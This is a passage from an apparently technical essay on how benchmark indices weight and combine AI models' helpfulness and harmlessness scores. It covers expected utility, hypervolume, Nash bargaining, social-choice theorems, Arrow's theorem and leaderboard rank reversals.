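These figures describe what statisticians call effective weights, as opposed to the nominal weights in the formula. Making the effective weights equal would not make an index neutral. The exchange rate is the same whether or not the tests correlate, and someone who has considered and accepted it has no reason to change it just because the models differ more in helpfulness. But a large gap between nominal and effective weights is worth investigating. If the four capability tests measure nearly the same thing, the index counts it four times. Readers who see "safety: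 20%" may also wrongly assume that safety decides a fifth of the ranking.

### Averaging over many weights

Some metrics avoid choosing one set of weights by averaging over many. One is expected utility, which Zintgraf and colleagues proposed in 2015 and which lets each imagined user pick the best model from a set. If *w* is a user's weight on harmlessness, then for two attributes

expected utility = average over *w* of [ max over models in the set of ( (1 − *w*)*h* + *ws* ) ]

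The weighted sum inside the brackets is called an inner product. The mean inner product uses the same sum but doesn't let users pick. It takes the scores that a steerable model actually gets when someone sets it to *w*:

mean inner product = average over *w* of [ (1 − *w*)*h*(*w*) + *w* *s*(*w*) ]

The difference between mean inner product and expected utility matters if a model's weight settings work badly. Suppose a steerable model gives A's scores when all the weight is on helpfulness, B's at equal weights and C's when all the weight is on harmlessness. Its mean inner product over the three settings is 83.3. If the model gave C's scores at the helpfulness setting and A's at the harmlessness setting, the mean would fall to 60, but expected utility and hypervolume would not change. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin,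 Strickland and Durand, 2026) uses the mean inner product but calls it expected utility.

In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) use a small reward model to steer a language model toward a stated mix of helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested eleven settings, with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and reported both hypervolume and the mean inner product.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
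|---|---|---|
| UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 |
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| MOD | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| Rewarded soups | 68.54 | 1.61 |

UniARM leads on both, but GenARM and MOD change places.

Bonin and colleagues count it as an advantage that expected utility, unlike hypervolume, needs no reference point. Adding a constant to one attribute's scores raises every method's average by the same amount, so it leaves rankings unchanged but does change percentage improvements. Xie and colleagues report a 30.2% improvement over PARM in mean inner product. If the helpfulness reward model gave every answer 5 more points, the two averages would be 6.08 and 5.25, and the improvement would shrink to 16% for the same answers.

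### Why uniform weights are a preference

Averaging over evenly spread weights does not treat all preferences alike, because the meaning of a weight depends on how the scores are scaled. If helpfulness and harmlessness both run from 0 to 100, a uniform draw of weights gives a median user who counts one point of harmlessness as worth one point of helpfulness. If harmlessness is rescaled to run from 0 to 200, the same draw gives a median user who counts one of the original harmlessness points as worth two points of helpfulness.

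This can reverse a comparison:

| Harmlessness scale | Expected utility of A and B | Expected utility of B and C | Users who prefer A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 77.1 | 74.5 | 57% |
| 0 to 200 | 111.3 | 118.0 | 40% |

Hypervolume measured from (0, 0) ranks A and B first on both scales, so on this point it is the more robust measure.

Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023) also ran into this problem in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, when they trained a simulated running robot to trade speed against energy use. Speed had the larger scale, and even though they had normalized the rewards, most of the best trade-offs they found were at the high-speed end. They warn that with evenly spaced weights, training and expected utility may both favor objectives with larger scales.

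One of Xie and colleagues' examples, an insulting question about a group of women, shows how large the effect can be. Across the eleven settings, UniARM's answers range from −5.18 to 8.00 on helpfulness and from −22.87 to 19.00 on harmlessness, a range more than three times as wide. At equal weights, its answer scores 0.96 on helpfulness and −7.31 on harmlessness, for an inner product of −3.2. The answer it gives when all the weight is on harmlessness, which rejects the question as a false and offensive stereotype, would have an inner product of 6.9 at equal weights. So by this metric, a user who wants an even balance should choose the setting with all the weight on harmlessness. Rejecting the question may well be the right answer, but it scores highest partly because of the reward models' units.

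The choice of which weights to test also matters. In a second test, Xie and colleagues added humor as a third attribute and used 36 sets of weights. Thirty of these give at least one attribute no weight, and 11 give harmlessness no weight. Probably few real users have such preferences. Adding attributes also brings back the problem of splitting. When weights are drawn uniformly over three attributes, each attribute gets one third on average, so if two of the three are safety tests, safety gets two thirds.

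One way to avoid the dependence on units is to describe users by their exchange rates instead of their weights. Suppose someone has evidence that users' exchange rates are spread evenly between 1 and 4 points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness. Of the three models, A would then be best for 11% of users and C for the other 89%. Rescaling harmlessness would change the numerical values of the exchange rates, but not these percentages.

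### Is expected utility better than hypervolume?

Hayes and colleagues argue that hypervolume doesn't correspond to anything a user values. They tested hypervolume and expected utility on a simulated dam, with separate rewards for avoiding floods and meeting the demand for water. When the set of solutions suddenly improved in the seventh round of training, expected utility almost doubled, while hypervolume rose by only 30%. They took this as a sign that hypervolume does not reflect the user's utility.

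This result is weaker evidence than it seems. Both measures improved, and only the percentages differed. A percentage change in expected utility depends on where the zero of the rewards is set, as in the comparison between UniARM and PARM. The change in hypervolume depends on the reference point, which in this test was the worst result from all of training. Other choices of zero or reference point could have made the two percentages equal without changing how the dam operated.

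Their conceptual argument is better. They point out that one new solution at the end of a front can increase hypervolume a lot even if users have little interest in it. For example, adding a model at (100, 30) to A, B and C adds 300 to the hypervolume, more than B's 216. If every user values a point of harmlessness at 1 point of helpfulness or more, none of them would choose the new model over A, so their expected utility would stay the same. But under uniform weights, a quarter of the imagined users would choose it. Expected utility therefore avoids this problem only if its distribution of preferences resembles that of real users, and Hayes and colleagues say that the method needs a good distribution.

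They also describe the maximum utility loss, a measure that needs no distribution. It is the most that any user could lose by choosing from a given set instead of from all available options. In the running example, it is 18 for the set of A and B and 22 for the set of B and C. These figures are the same as Li and Yao's smallest total distances, so doubling the harmlessness scale reverses this order too.

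Expected utility, as most researchers calculate it, also gives no credit for points like B, which no user who combines scores with a weighted sum would choose. Felten and colleagues left the measure out of another test, in which a submarine has to collect treasure while keeping its journey short, because the front of best trade-offs bends inward and contains such points. Hypervolume gives credit for them, but it still ranked their own method, which found several points between the two ends of the front, below a rival that found only the ends. The definition of expected utility allows for users who combine scores in other ways, but then someone has to choose a combining formula as well as a distribution of weights.

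## What do adding, multiplying and taking the worst score assume?

After setting the reference point, scale and weights, a metric's designer still has to choose a combining formula. Most composite scores add the attribute scores, multiply them or keep only the lowest. The table below applies each formula to the raw helpfulness and harmlessness scores of models A, B and C, with equal weights and a reference point of (0, 0).

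| Formula | A (90, 60) | B (68, 72) | C (50, 90) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 150 | 140 | 140 | A |
| Product | 5,400 | 4,896 | 4,500 | A |
| Worst score | 60 | 68 | 50 | B |

The formulas differ mainly in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a model scores 60 on both attributes and its harmlessness then falls. To keep the same composite score, it needs this much helpfulness:

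| Harmlessness falls to | Sum | Product | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 72 | no amount is enough |
| 40 | 80 | 90 | no amount is enough |
| 30 | 90 | 120 (off the scale) | no amount is enough |
| 20 | 100 | 180 (off the scale) | no amount is enough |

Under the sum, a point of harmlessness is always worth one point of helpfulness. Under the product, it is worth *h* ÷ *s* points, so it is worth more as harmlessness falls, and nothing makes up for a score of zero. Taking the worst score allows no compensation, so only more harmlessness raises A's result and only more helpfulness raises C's. It also ties B with a model at (68, 100), although that model dominates B. A variant called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest scores.

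All three formulas belong to one family, the power means:

*M*ₚ = ((*h*ᵖ + *s*ᵖ) ÷ 2)^(1/*p*), with exchange rate (*h* ÷ *s*)^(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks models as the product does, and as *p* falls toward minus infinity it becomes the worst score. F1, which combines two kinds of error, uses *p* = −1. A still beats B at that value, 72.0 to 69.9. B scores higher only when *p* is below about −2.5, where one more point of harmlessness raises A's combined score about as much as four more points of helpfulness.

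Multiplying scores protects less against a single low score when there are many attributes. With two attributes scored from 0 to 100, a geometric mean of 75 guarantees that neither score is below 56. With ten attributes and the same mean, one score can be as low as 5.6 if the other nine are perfect.

### Why no weighted sum puts B first

No option dominates B, yet B loses under every set of weights in a sum. If a point of harmlessness is worth *k* points of helpfulness, the totals are 90 + 60*k* for A, 68 + 72*k* for B and 50 + 90*k* for C. B beats A only if *k* is above 1.83, and beats C only if *k* is below 1. B comes closest to winning between those values, but still loses. With weights of 3 on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness, for example, A and C both total 510 and B totals 492.

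*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains this geometrically. All score pairs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximizing the sum means moving this line outward until it reaches the last available model. B lies slightly inside the straight line from C to A, so at any slope the moving line passes B before it reaches at least one of A and C. Models like B, which are on the Pareto front but never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights, are called unsupported.

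Lines of equal product are curved, so multiplying can select a model in a dent in the front, and B has the highest product for some reference points. Taking the worst score can select any undominated model with positive scores, given suitable weights. For example, dividing each model's helpfulness by B's score of 68 and its harmlessness by B's score of 72, then taking the lower result, gives B a 1 and gives less than 1 to every model that doesn't match or beat B on both.

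Das and Dennis also explain why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced models, even on a front that bulges outward. For example, suppose harmlessness equals 100 − *h*²/100 along the front, and the weight on harmlessness falls from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.1. The best models for the first seven weights have helpfulness scores of 0, 6, 13, 21, 33, 50 and 75, and the best model for each of the last four has a score of 100. Someone who tested these eleven settings would find no models with scores between 75 and 100.

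If a developer can mix models, it may not matter that sums never rank B first. Sending a random half of all requests to A and the rest to C gives average scores of (70, 75), which dominate B's scores. For every unsupported model, some mixture has average scores that dominate it in this way. A developer who can mix models and cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by ignoring B.

But averages may hide a problem with mixing A and B. Suppose each model always treats the same prompt in the same way. An attacker who keeps resending a dangerous prompt will eventually reach A, which gives harmful answers to 40 of every 100 prompts. B alone gives harmful answers to only 28 of every 100, however often the attacker tries.

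### Hypervolume as a bargaining solution

Economists face the same choice of formula when they combine several people's well-being into a judgment about society. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being. The maximin rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the well-being of the worst-off person. The multiplication formula comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining.

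In Nash's problem, two people can agree on any outcome in a given set, and the disagreement point is their fallback. Freixas, Hoerl and Zwicker (2023), in *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index*, describe the setting, in which each person's gains are measurable but not comparable with the other's. Nash required a solution to satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: no other available outcome dominates the chosen one.
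- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit of one person's scale doesn't change the chosen outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that were not chosen doesn't change the choice.

Nash proved that if the set is closed, bounded and convex, only one solution satisfies all four conditions. It maximizes the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. If helpfulness and harmlessness replace the two people, and the reference point replaces the disagreement point, this product is the hypervolume of a single model.

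The running example shows how the axioms lead to a product. If requests can be split between A and C in any proportion, the available scores form a convex set. Measured from (0, 0), the product of the two scores is largest when 87.5% of requests go to A and the rest to C, which gives scores of (85, 63.75).

1. Divide helpfulness by 85 and harmlessness by 63.75. The mixture is now at (1, 1), and the line from C to A becomes the line where the two scores add up to 2.
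2. Consider the whole triangle under that line. It is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require the choice of (1, 1).
3. Remove the parts of the triangle that no mixture can reach. By independence, (1, 1) remains the choice.
4. Undo the rescaling. By scale invariance, the choice is (85, 63.75).

The second step assumes symmetry, meaning that the attributes are treated alike. Without that axiom, products with unequal exponents also qualify. Nash's theorem also requires a convex set of options. Three separate models that nobody can mix don't form one, so his proof doesn't justify using the formula to rank them.

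In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Kaneko and Nakamura used the product to rank social states as well as bargains. They had to assume a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, and they multiplied people's gains over that state. A reference point taken from the lowest scores in a particular comparison doesn't have that meaning. It isn't like a disagreement point either, because attributes don't bargain and so have no fallback that takes effect when bargaining fails.

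Other bargaining rules lead to other choices. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (Binois, Habbal and Picheny, 2021) treats each objective as a player and recommends the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. This solution measures each player's gain as a share of the distance from the disagreement point to that player's best possible result, then looks for equal shares. If no available option gives equal shares, the paper's version maximizes the smallest share. With (50, 60) as the disagreement point, the shares equal the min–max scores of A, B and C. B wins because its smallest share is 40%, while A and C each have a share of zero. Binois and colleagues acknowledge that the solution depends strongly on the disagreement point, and that taking the logarithm of one objective can move the solution along the Pareto front.

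*FedHV* (Dehghanpour, Azimi-Abarghouyi and Brinton, 2026) applies the Nash product to training. The method trains one model for several prediction tasks, using data that stays with many separate clients. For each task, it subtracts the current loss (a measure of error) from a fixed reference loss, and it maximizes the product of these differences. In practice, this gives each task a weight proportional to one over its difference, so the task closest to its reference loss gets the most weight. If the differences are 2 and 0.5, the weights are 20% and 80%.

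One baseline gives every task the same fixed weight, which amounts to maximizing a sum. Changing from this sum to a product mattered most where one task lagged far behind. On two image-recognition tasks of very different difficulty, the product raised accuracy on the harder task from 51.3% to 53.0% in one setting and from 56.2% to 57.6% in another. On five tasks of similar difficulty, the two approaches differed by at most 0.14 percentage points on the worst task, and equal weights gave slightly higher average accuracy.

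Dehghanpour and colleagues call their objective a "reference-dependent Nash-welfare surrogate." They don't claim to solve Nash's bargaining problem, because the results a neural network can achieve generally don't form a convex set. They also warn that balance among tasks doesn't guarantee fairness to clients, demographic groups or society.

### What each formula needs from the scores

The formulas also rely on different information in the scores. Doubling all harmlessness scores, or subtracting 50 from all of them, changes the winner under some formulas and leaves it alone under others:

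| Formula | What the scores must provide | Raw scores | Harmlessness doubled | Harmlessness minus 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | points of comparable size | A | C | A |
| Product | a meaningful zero on each attribute | A | A | C |
| Worst score | comparable levels, so that 70 is equally good on both | B | A | C |

*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys general results about this dependence by Amartya Sen, Kevin Roberts and other social choice theorists. For each result, the theorists specify which changes of scale carry no information, then find the formulas whose rankings stay the same under all those changes.

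If each attribute has its own arbitrary unit and zero, every continuous ranking that puts a model first when it is better on all attributes must depend on one attribute alone. This result is closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the next section explains. Suppose a formula ranks A, which scores 90 on helpfulness and 60 on harmlessness, above C, which scores 50 and 90. Changing the units and zeros can turn A's scores into (51, 1) and leave C's at (50, 90). The formula must still rank A above C, because the units and zeros were arbitrary. The same argument works for any pair in which one model is more helpful and the other more harmless, so helpfulness decides every conflict.

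Scores can be added when a point is the same size on every attribute, even if the zeros are arbitrary. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that if the ranking must also treat attributes alike and respect dominance, only the equal-weight sum works.

Suppose only levels are comparable, and a continuous ranking treats attributes alike and favors a model that is better on all of them. The ranking must then be based on a single position in each model's sorted scores, which can be the lowest, the highest or one in between. With two attributes, anyone who doesn't want to judge models by their best score must use the worst.

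Comparing both levels and differences still doesn't open up the whole family of power means. For three or more attributes, Blackorby and Bossert give a theorem with these conditions:

- The ranking treats attributes alike and respects dominance.
- Attributes on which two models tie have no influence on their order.
- The ranking doesn't always favor the more unequal scores.
- Changing the common unit or the common zero makes no difference.

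Only leximin and rankings that follow the sum whenever two sums differ can satisfy all of these conditions. The power means between them need a fixed zero. Ranking by the worst score fails the condition about ties, because two models that both score 50 on a third attribute and higher on the others tie, whatever their other scores are. Roberts's *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006) later criticized this approach, partly because rules that use only comparable levels and differences cannot address a range of questions about distribution.

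For products, Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, give the exact conditions. Suppose all scores are positive, each attribute has a fixed zero, and each has its own arbitrary unit. Every continuous ranking that respects dominance is then a weighted product,

*h*ᵃ × *s*ᵇ, with *a* and *b* both positive

A continuous ranking that doesn't depend on the attributes' units must match the ranking from a weighted product. Multiplying an attribute's scores by a constant adds a constant to their logarithms, so shifting all the scores along either axis of a logarithmic plot doesn't change their ranking. For example, if helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (90, 60) tie with (45, 80), then (60, 30) must tie with (30, 40), because both changes halve helpfulness and raise harmlessness by a third. Repeating such steps, and using continuity to fill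 the gaps, shows that tied scores lie on parallel straight lines in the logarithmic plot. A weighted sum of logarithms has exactly these lines, and it gives the same ranking as a weighted product. Continuity is needed to exclude rules that give one attribute strict priority and use the other only to break ties.

The theorem doesn't determine the exponents. A point of harmlessness is worth (*b* ÷ *a*) × (*h* ÷ *s*) points of helpfulness, so choosing the ratio of the exponents is still a value judgment.

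If scores can be zero, a product ties (100, 0) with (50, 0), although the first is better on one attribute and equal on the other. Weymark and Tsui prove that no continuous ranking that ignores units can avoid such failures. If scores can also be negative, then even if we only require that a model that is better on every attribute rank higher, the only such rankings left are those by a single attribute.

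Reward models often produce negative scores. Li and colleagues trained one version of Mistral-7B only on helpfulness and another only on harmlessness. Each version has one negative score, so their products are negative, at −112 and −94 respectively. A model at (−8, −12) would rank first even though both versions dominate it, because its two negative scores multiply to +96.

These theorems are a weaker argument for products than they may seem. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object that the standard framework doesn't distinguish a change of scale from a real change. Suppose the harmlessness scores of all models are half as high as last year. The testers may have changed their unit, or the models may have become more dangerous. A formula that ignores units must rank the models the same way in both cases, yet someone might reasonably give safety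 more weight when all the models are dangerous. Morreau and Weymark therefore state the scale along with the scores, and require the ranking to stay the same only when the scale alone has changed. If harmlessness is the percentage of safe answers on a fixed test, the unit is known, so the formula doesn't need to ignore it.

Ignoring units can also conflict with rewarding balance. Freixas and colleagues discuss the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. It works like a worst score, since it treats one paper as comparable to one citation. Their alternative multiplies the number of papers by the number of citations each has, finds the largest product, and takes its square root. Someone with 10 papers cited 40 times each has an h-index of 10 but scores 20 on the alternative. Someone with 15 papers cited 15 times each scores 15 on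 both, and so ranks higher on the h-index but lower on the alternative.

Freixas and colleagues consider comparing the number of papers with the number of citations arbitrary. But they concede that their index can reward a very lopsided record, such as a huge number of barely cited papers, and recommend excluding extreme proportions. The same problem arises with AI models, because calling B more balanced than A requires judging which helpfulness score is as good as a harmlessness score of 72, and a formula that ignores units can't use that judgment.

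### Attributes are not people

In welfare economics, multiplying people's scores or taking the worst one appeals to those who care about fairness. A sum can favor making one person miserable so that others gain slightly more in total, and that person has grounds for complaint. A low harmlessness score may be bad for many people, but attributes themselves can't be treated unfairly, so fairness between them is no reason to choose a formula.

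Fairness matters when the numbers being multiplied measure results for different people or organizations. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, study decisions in which several parties each have their own objectives. In planning drone routes, for example, regulators emphasize safety and operators emphasize cost. Researchers usually calculate hypervolume or a similar measure for each party and average the results, but this average can rise even if one party does much worse. Zhao and colleagues instead base their measure on a Nash product of the parties' results.

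An AI evaluation could do something similar by estimating how programmers, patients and potential fraud victims would each fare under a given model. Multiplying helpfulness by harmlessness is a poor substitute because the two attributes don't correspond to separate groups of people. A harmful answer can hurt the user who asked, and a helpful one may benefit people outside the conversation.

What the scores mean in practice can still justify limiting compensation. Suppose the two scores are the percentages of answers to the same prompts that are helpful and that are safe. If an answer has value only when it is both, and helpfulness and safety are independent, the share of valuable answers is the product of the two scores, which is 54% for A, 49% for B and 45% for C.

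If helpfulness and safety are related, multiplying their averages can give a badly wrong estimate of the share of answers that are both helpful and safe. For example, one model might give helpful but unsafe answers half the time and safe but useless ones the other half, while another gives answers that are both helpful and safe half the time and neither the rest of the time. Both models average 50% on helpfulness and 50% on safety, so the product is 25% for each, but the true shares are 0% and 50%. Yuan and colleagues avoided this error in training GPT-5 by multiplying helpfulness by safety for each answer, but hypervolume calculated from average scores is still subject to it.

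A sum fits better than a product when each additional helpful answer does the same amount of good and each additional harmful answer does the same amount of damage, because the total effect is then a weighted sum of the two rates. Taking the worst score would fit if a model were only as valuable as its weakest attribute, but someone would then have to establish which level of one attribute limits the model's value as much as a given level of the other.

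### The dispute over the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, which compares countries on life expectancy, education and income. Until 2010, the index was the arithmetic mean of three scaled scores. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so that strength in one area would no longer fully make up for weakness in another.

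Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much annual income per person the new index treats as worth one extra year of life expectancy. The answer ranged from $0.51 in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in the richest countries. The index uses the logarithm of income, with a minimum of $163, and sets the minimum life expectancy at 20 years. For a country with income *y* and life expectancy *L*, the exchange rate is therefore

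dollars of income that one year of life is worth = *y* × ln(*y* ÷ 163) ÷ (*L* − 20)

In the 2010 data, Zimbabwe had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, which puts the value of a year of life there at about $0.50. In Qatar, with an income of $79,426 and a life expectancy of 76, the value is about $8,800. An arithmetic mean of the same scaled scores would have given about $18 and $8,200, so multiplying cut the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe by a factor of 36 and slightly raised it in Qatar. If life expectancy in Zimbabwe had fallen from 47 to 42, about $3 more income per person would have kept the index at the same level.

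Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, who worked on UNDP's report, had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *The HDI 2010* (2011). They argued that the index measures capabilities (what people are able to do and be) rather than welfare, and that its exchange rates don't put a price on life. In their view, a low figure in a poor country reflects how much extra income expands the options of people who have very little.

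The logarithm already allows for the fact that extra income matters more to people who have very little, and it accounts for most of the difference between $8,200 in Qatar and $18 in Zimbabwe under the arithmetic mean. The further fall to 50 cents occurs because Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero, and a product places a very high value on raising such a score. The score was that low because UNDP had taken the $163 minimum from the lowest income in its data, which was Zimbabwe's own in 2008. Ravallion proposed a different formula that still limits compensation, along with an explicit statement of the trade-offs in the index.

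## Does ranking models on each attribute avoid the problem?

Adding, multiplying and taking the worst score all require the sizes of the scores to be meaningful. An alternative is to keep only the order of the models on each attribute and combine these orders the way an election combines ballots, with the models as candidates and each attribute supplying one ballot. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for comparisons that mix qualities with no common unit, such as accuracy and computing cost. Orders need no units, and they stay the same under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher, including the nonlinear rescalings that can change a hypervolume ranking.

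### Voting with two attributes

Model A scores 90 on helpfulness and 60 on harmlessness, model B scores 68 and 72, and model C scores 50 and 90. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on helpfulness and C, B, A on harmlessness. Majority voting compares models two at a time and favors the one that is ahead on more attributes. Here each model in a pair is ahead on one attribute, so all three comparisons are ties.

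Rules that award points for each place don't separate A from C either, but they disagree about B:

| Rule | Points for 1st, 2nd and 3rd place | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dowdall | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Picking a rule therefore means deciding whether two second places are better than a first and a last. No rule that treats the attributes alike and the models alike can put A ahead of C, because swapping the attributes and swapping the names A and C leaves the rankings unchanged.

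The ballots would be the same if B scored (89, 89) or (51, 61). At (89, 89), B is within a point of the best model on both attributes, and at (51, 61) it is within a point of the worst. Many people would choose B in the first case but not the second, but a voting rule must give the same result in both.

Weights give only coarse control over the result here. If harmlessness gets 51% of the votes, it decides every majority comparison between models that differ on it, just as it would with 100%.

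Calling A, B and C equally good doesn't work either. Suppose we add model F at (60, 50). F is more helpful than C but less harmless, so F and C tie, and A and C tie as well. If tied models were equally good, A and F would be equally good too, but A is better than F on both attributes.

### Arrow's theorem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, earlier writers on voting studied particular procedures and compared their properties. The economist Kenneth Arrow started from a list of requirements and asked which procedures could meet them. Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three models and two attributes, no procedure meets all of these:

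- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of orders on the attributes.
- Ordering: the result is a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and contains no cycles.
- Weak Pareto: a model that is ahead of another on every attribute ranks above it.
- Non-dictatorship: no attribute decides every comparison between models that differ on it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two models depends only on how those two compare on each attribute.

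(Nash's bargaining axiom has the same name but is a different condition.)

With two attributes, a few steps show why the conditions clash:

1. Suppose a procedure ranks A above C. A is more helpful and C is more harmless, so the procedure has sided with helpfulness.
2. Add a model G at (40, 80). C is ahead of G on both attributes, so C ranks above G.
3. A must then rank above G, although G is more harmless than A. By independence, C's presence can't matter to this result, so the procedure sides with helpfulness between A and G too.
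4. Repeating the argument for other pairs shows that helpfulness decides every conflict, which makes it a dictator.

If the procedure ranks C above A, then by the same reasoning harmlessness is the dictator. If it ties A and C, adding F leads to a contradiction.

This matches the previous section's result for scores with arbitrary units and zeros. Rankings contain even less information than those scores, so using them can't avoid that result.

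### A cycle among three language models

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these conflicts in HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They treated metrics such as accuracy and running time as the voters. On formal logic, three models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
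| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. This is a Condorcet cycle. Whichever model is ranked first, another beats it on two of the three metrics.

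Every lead counts as one vote, however small it is. GPT-3.5 therefore beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, even though it gets only 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 gets 65%.

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They counted a subject if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models. This shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that most comparisons contain one. In another test, they compared 83 groups of three to nine models on every subject, using only accuracy, time and length. Majority voting gave a complete ranking without cycles in 3,825 of the 4,731 cases, or 81%.

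### Why win rates depend on the other models

The Borda count can't produce cycles, because it gives each model a total. On each attribute, a model gets one point for every model it beats. Mean win rate, which HELM originally used, is the share of all its comparisons that a model wins. With *m* models, *n* attributes and no ties,

mean win rate = Borda points ÷ (*n* × (*m* − 1))

The divisor is the same for every model, so the two methods always give the same order. Ranking models by their average place also gives that order.

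But all three methods violate independence. Adding a model gives each existing model an extra Borda point for every attribute on which it beats the new one. A, B and C tie at 2 points each. Adding F at (60, 50) puts C behind A and B, although none of the three has changed. A and B now have 4 points and C has 3, because F is more helpful than C.

Gordienko and colleagues give an example from high school world history. They ranked the 15 most accurate models by average place on accuracy, time and length, and Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus lost a place on time. Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth overall, and GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth. Adding one model reversed the order of at least two existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

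*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) includes an example that suggests how a developer could exploit this. Three models, here called X, Y and Z, take nine tests. X and Y tie with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. A fourth model then joins, and it loses to Y on all nine tests but beats X on three. Y now leads X by 19 wins to 16, out of 27 comparisons each, although X still beats Y on six of the nine tests. Y's developer could get this result by submitting a slightly weaker version of Y as a separate entry.

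Unlike the rank reversals caused by min–max scaling, this one involves no scores at all.

### How much the choice of rule has mattered

Rofin and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older sets of language tests, using several voting rules. On GLUE, human test-takers rose 13 places to second under the plurality and Dowdall rules because they had the best score on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, three of the rules ranked the humans first, but the AI system with the highest average score stayed first under the Borda count.

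They also measured how often adding a system changes the order of two existing ones. They started with a random pair from the GLUE leaderboard and added the other systems one at a time. The order of the pair changed about eight times per run under the Borda count and about three times under the Copeland rule, which subtracts a system's majority defeats from its majority wins. It never changed when they averaged the raw scores. Averaging satisfies independence because it uses the sizes of the scores, which means it also sets how many points on one task make up for a point lost on another.

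Voting doesn't remove the need for weights. On SuperGLUE, 10 of the 22 systems can each beat or tie every other system in majority votes under some set of task weights. Rofin and colleagues also compared seven language models on performance, efficiency and fairness. Efficiency had four measures per task, and when each measure had an equal vote, the Borda count favored two small, efficient models. They then gave the three groups of measures weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. DistilBERT won when they combined all the ballots at once, but ALBERT won when they first ranked the models within each group.

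Zhang and Hardt studied 11 benchmarks that rank models by win rate. For each benchmark, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models whose inclusion would most change the order of that top fifth. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the list or more. Such large moves may not be typical, because the search was for the worst case. The changes tended to be larger in more diverse benchmarks, meaning those whose tasks rank the models more differently.

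They found a stronger relationship in seven benchmarks that average scores. For these, they replaced some of the correct answers on each task with random ones. They call this change irrelevant because it preserves the order of the models on that task. But it also shrinks all the differences between models on the task by the same proportion, which is equivalent to lowering the task's weight. So the result for these benchmarks is about sensitivity to weights, and the change is irrelevant only if the original weights had no justification.

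A benchmark made of copies of one task is perfectly stable because models rank the same on every copy. Helpfulness and harmlessness are useful as separate attributes because models sometimes rank differently on them, so a comparison that uses both can't be made stable this way.

### The same problem in choosing scientific theories

Philosophers of science have debated a problem with the same structure. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists who agree on the criteria for a good theory, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, can reasonably weight them differently. He concluded that many methods of choosing a theory are acceptable and none is neutral.

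Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable for choosing theories, no acceptable method exists, and the difficulty is worse than Kuhn thought. Okasha then looks for conditions to give up. One option is to let a single criterion decide and use the others only to break ties. This violates only non-dictatorship, and some empiricists might accept it if the deciding criterion is fit with the data. Okasha objects that data contain errors, so the theory that fits them most closely is not always the best.

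### Bringing the scores back

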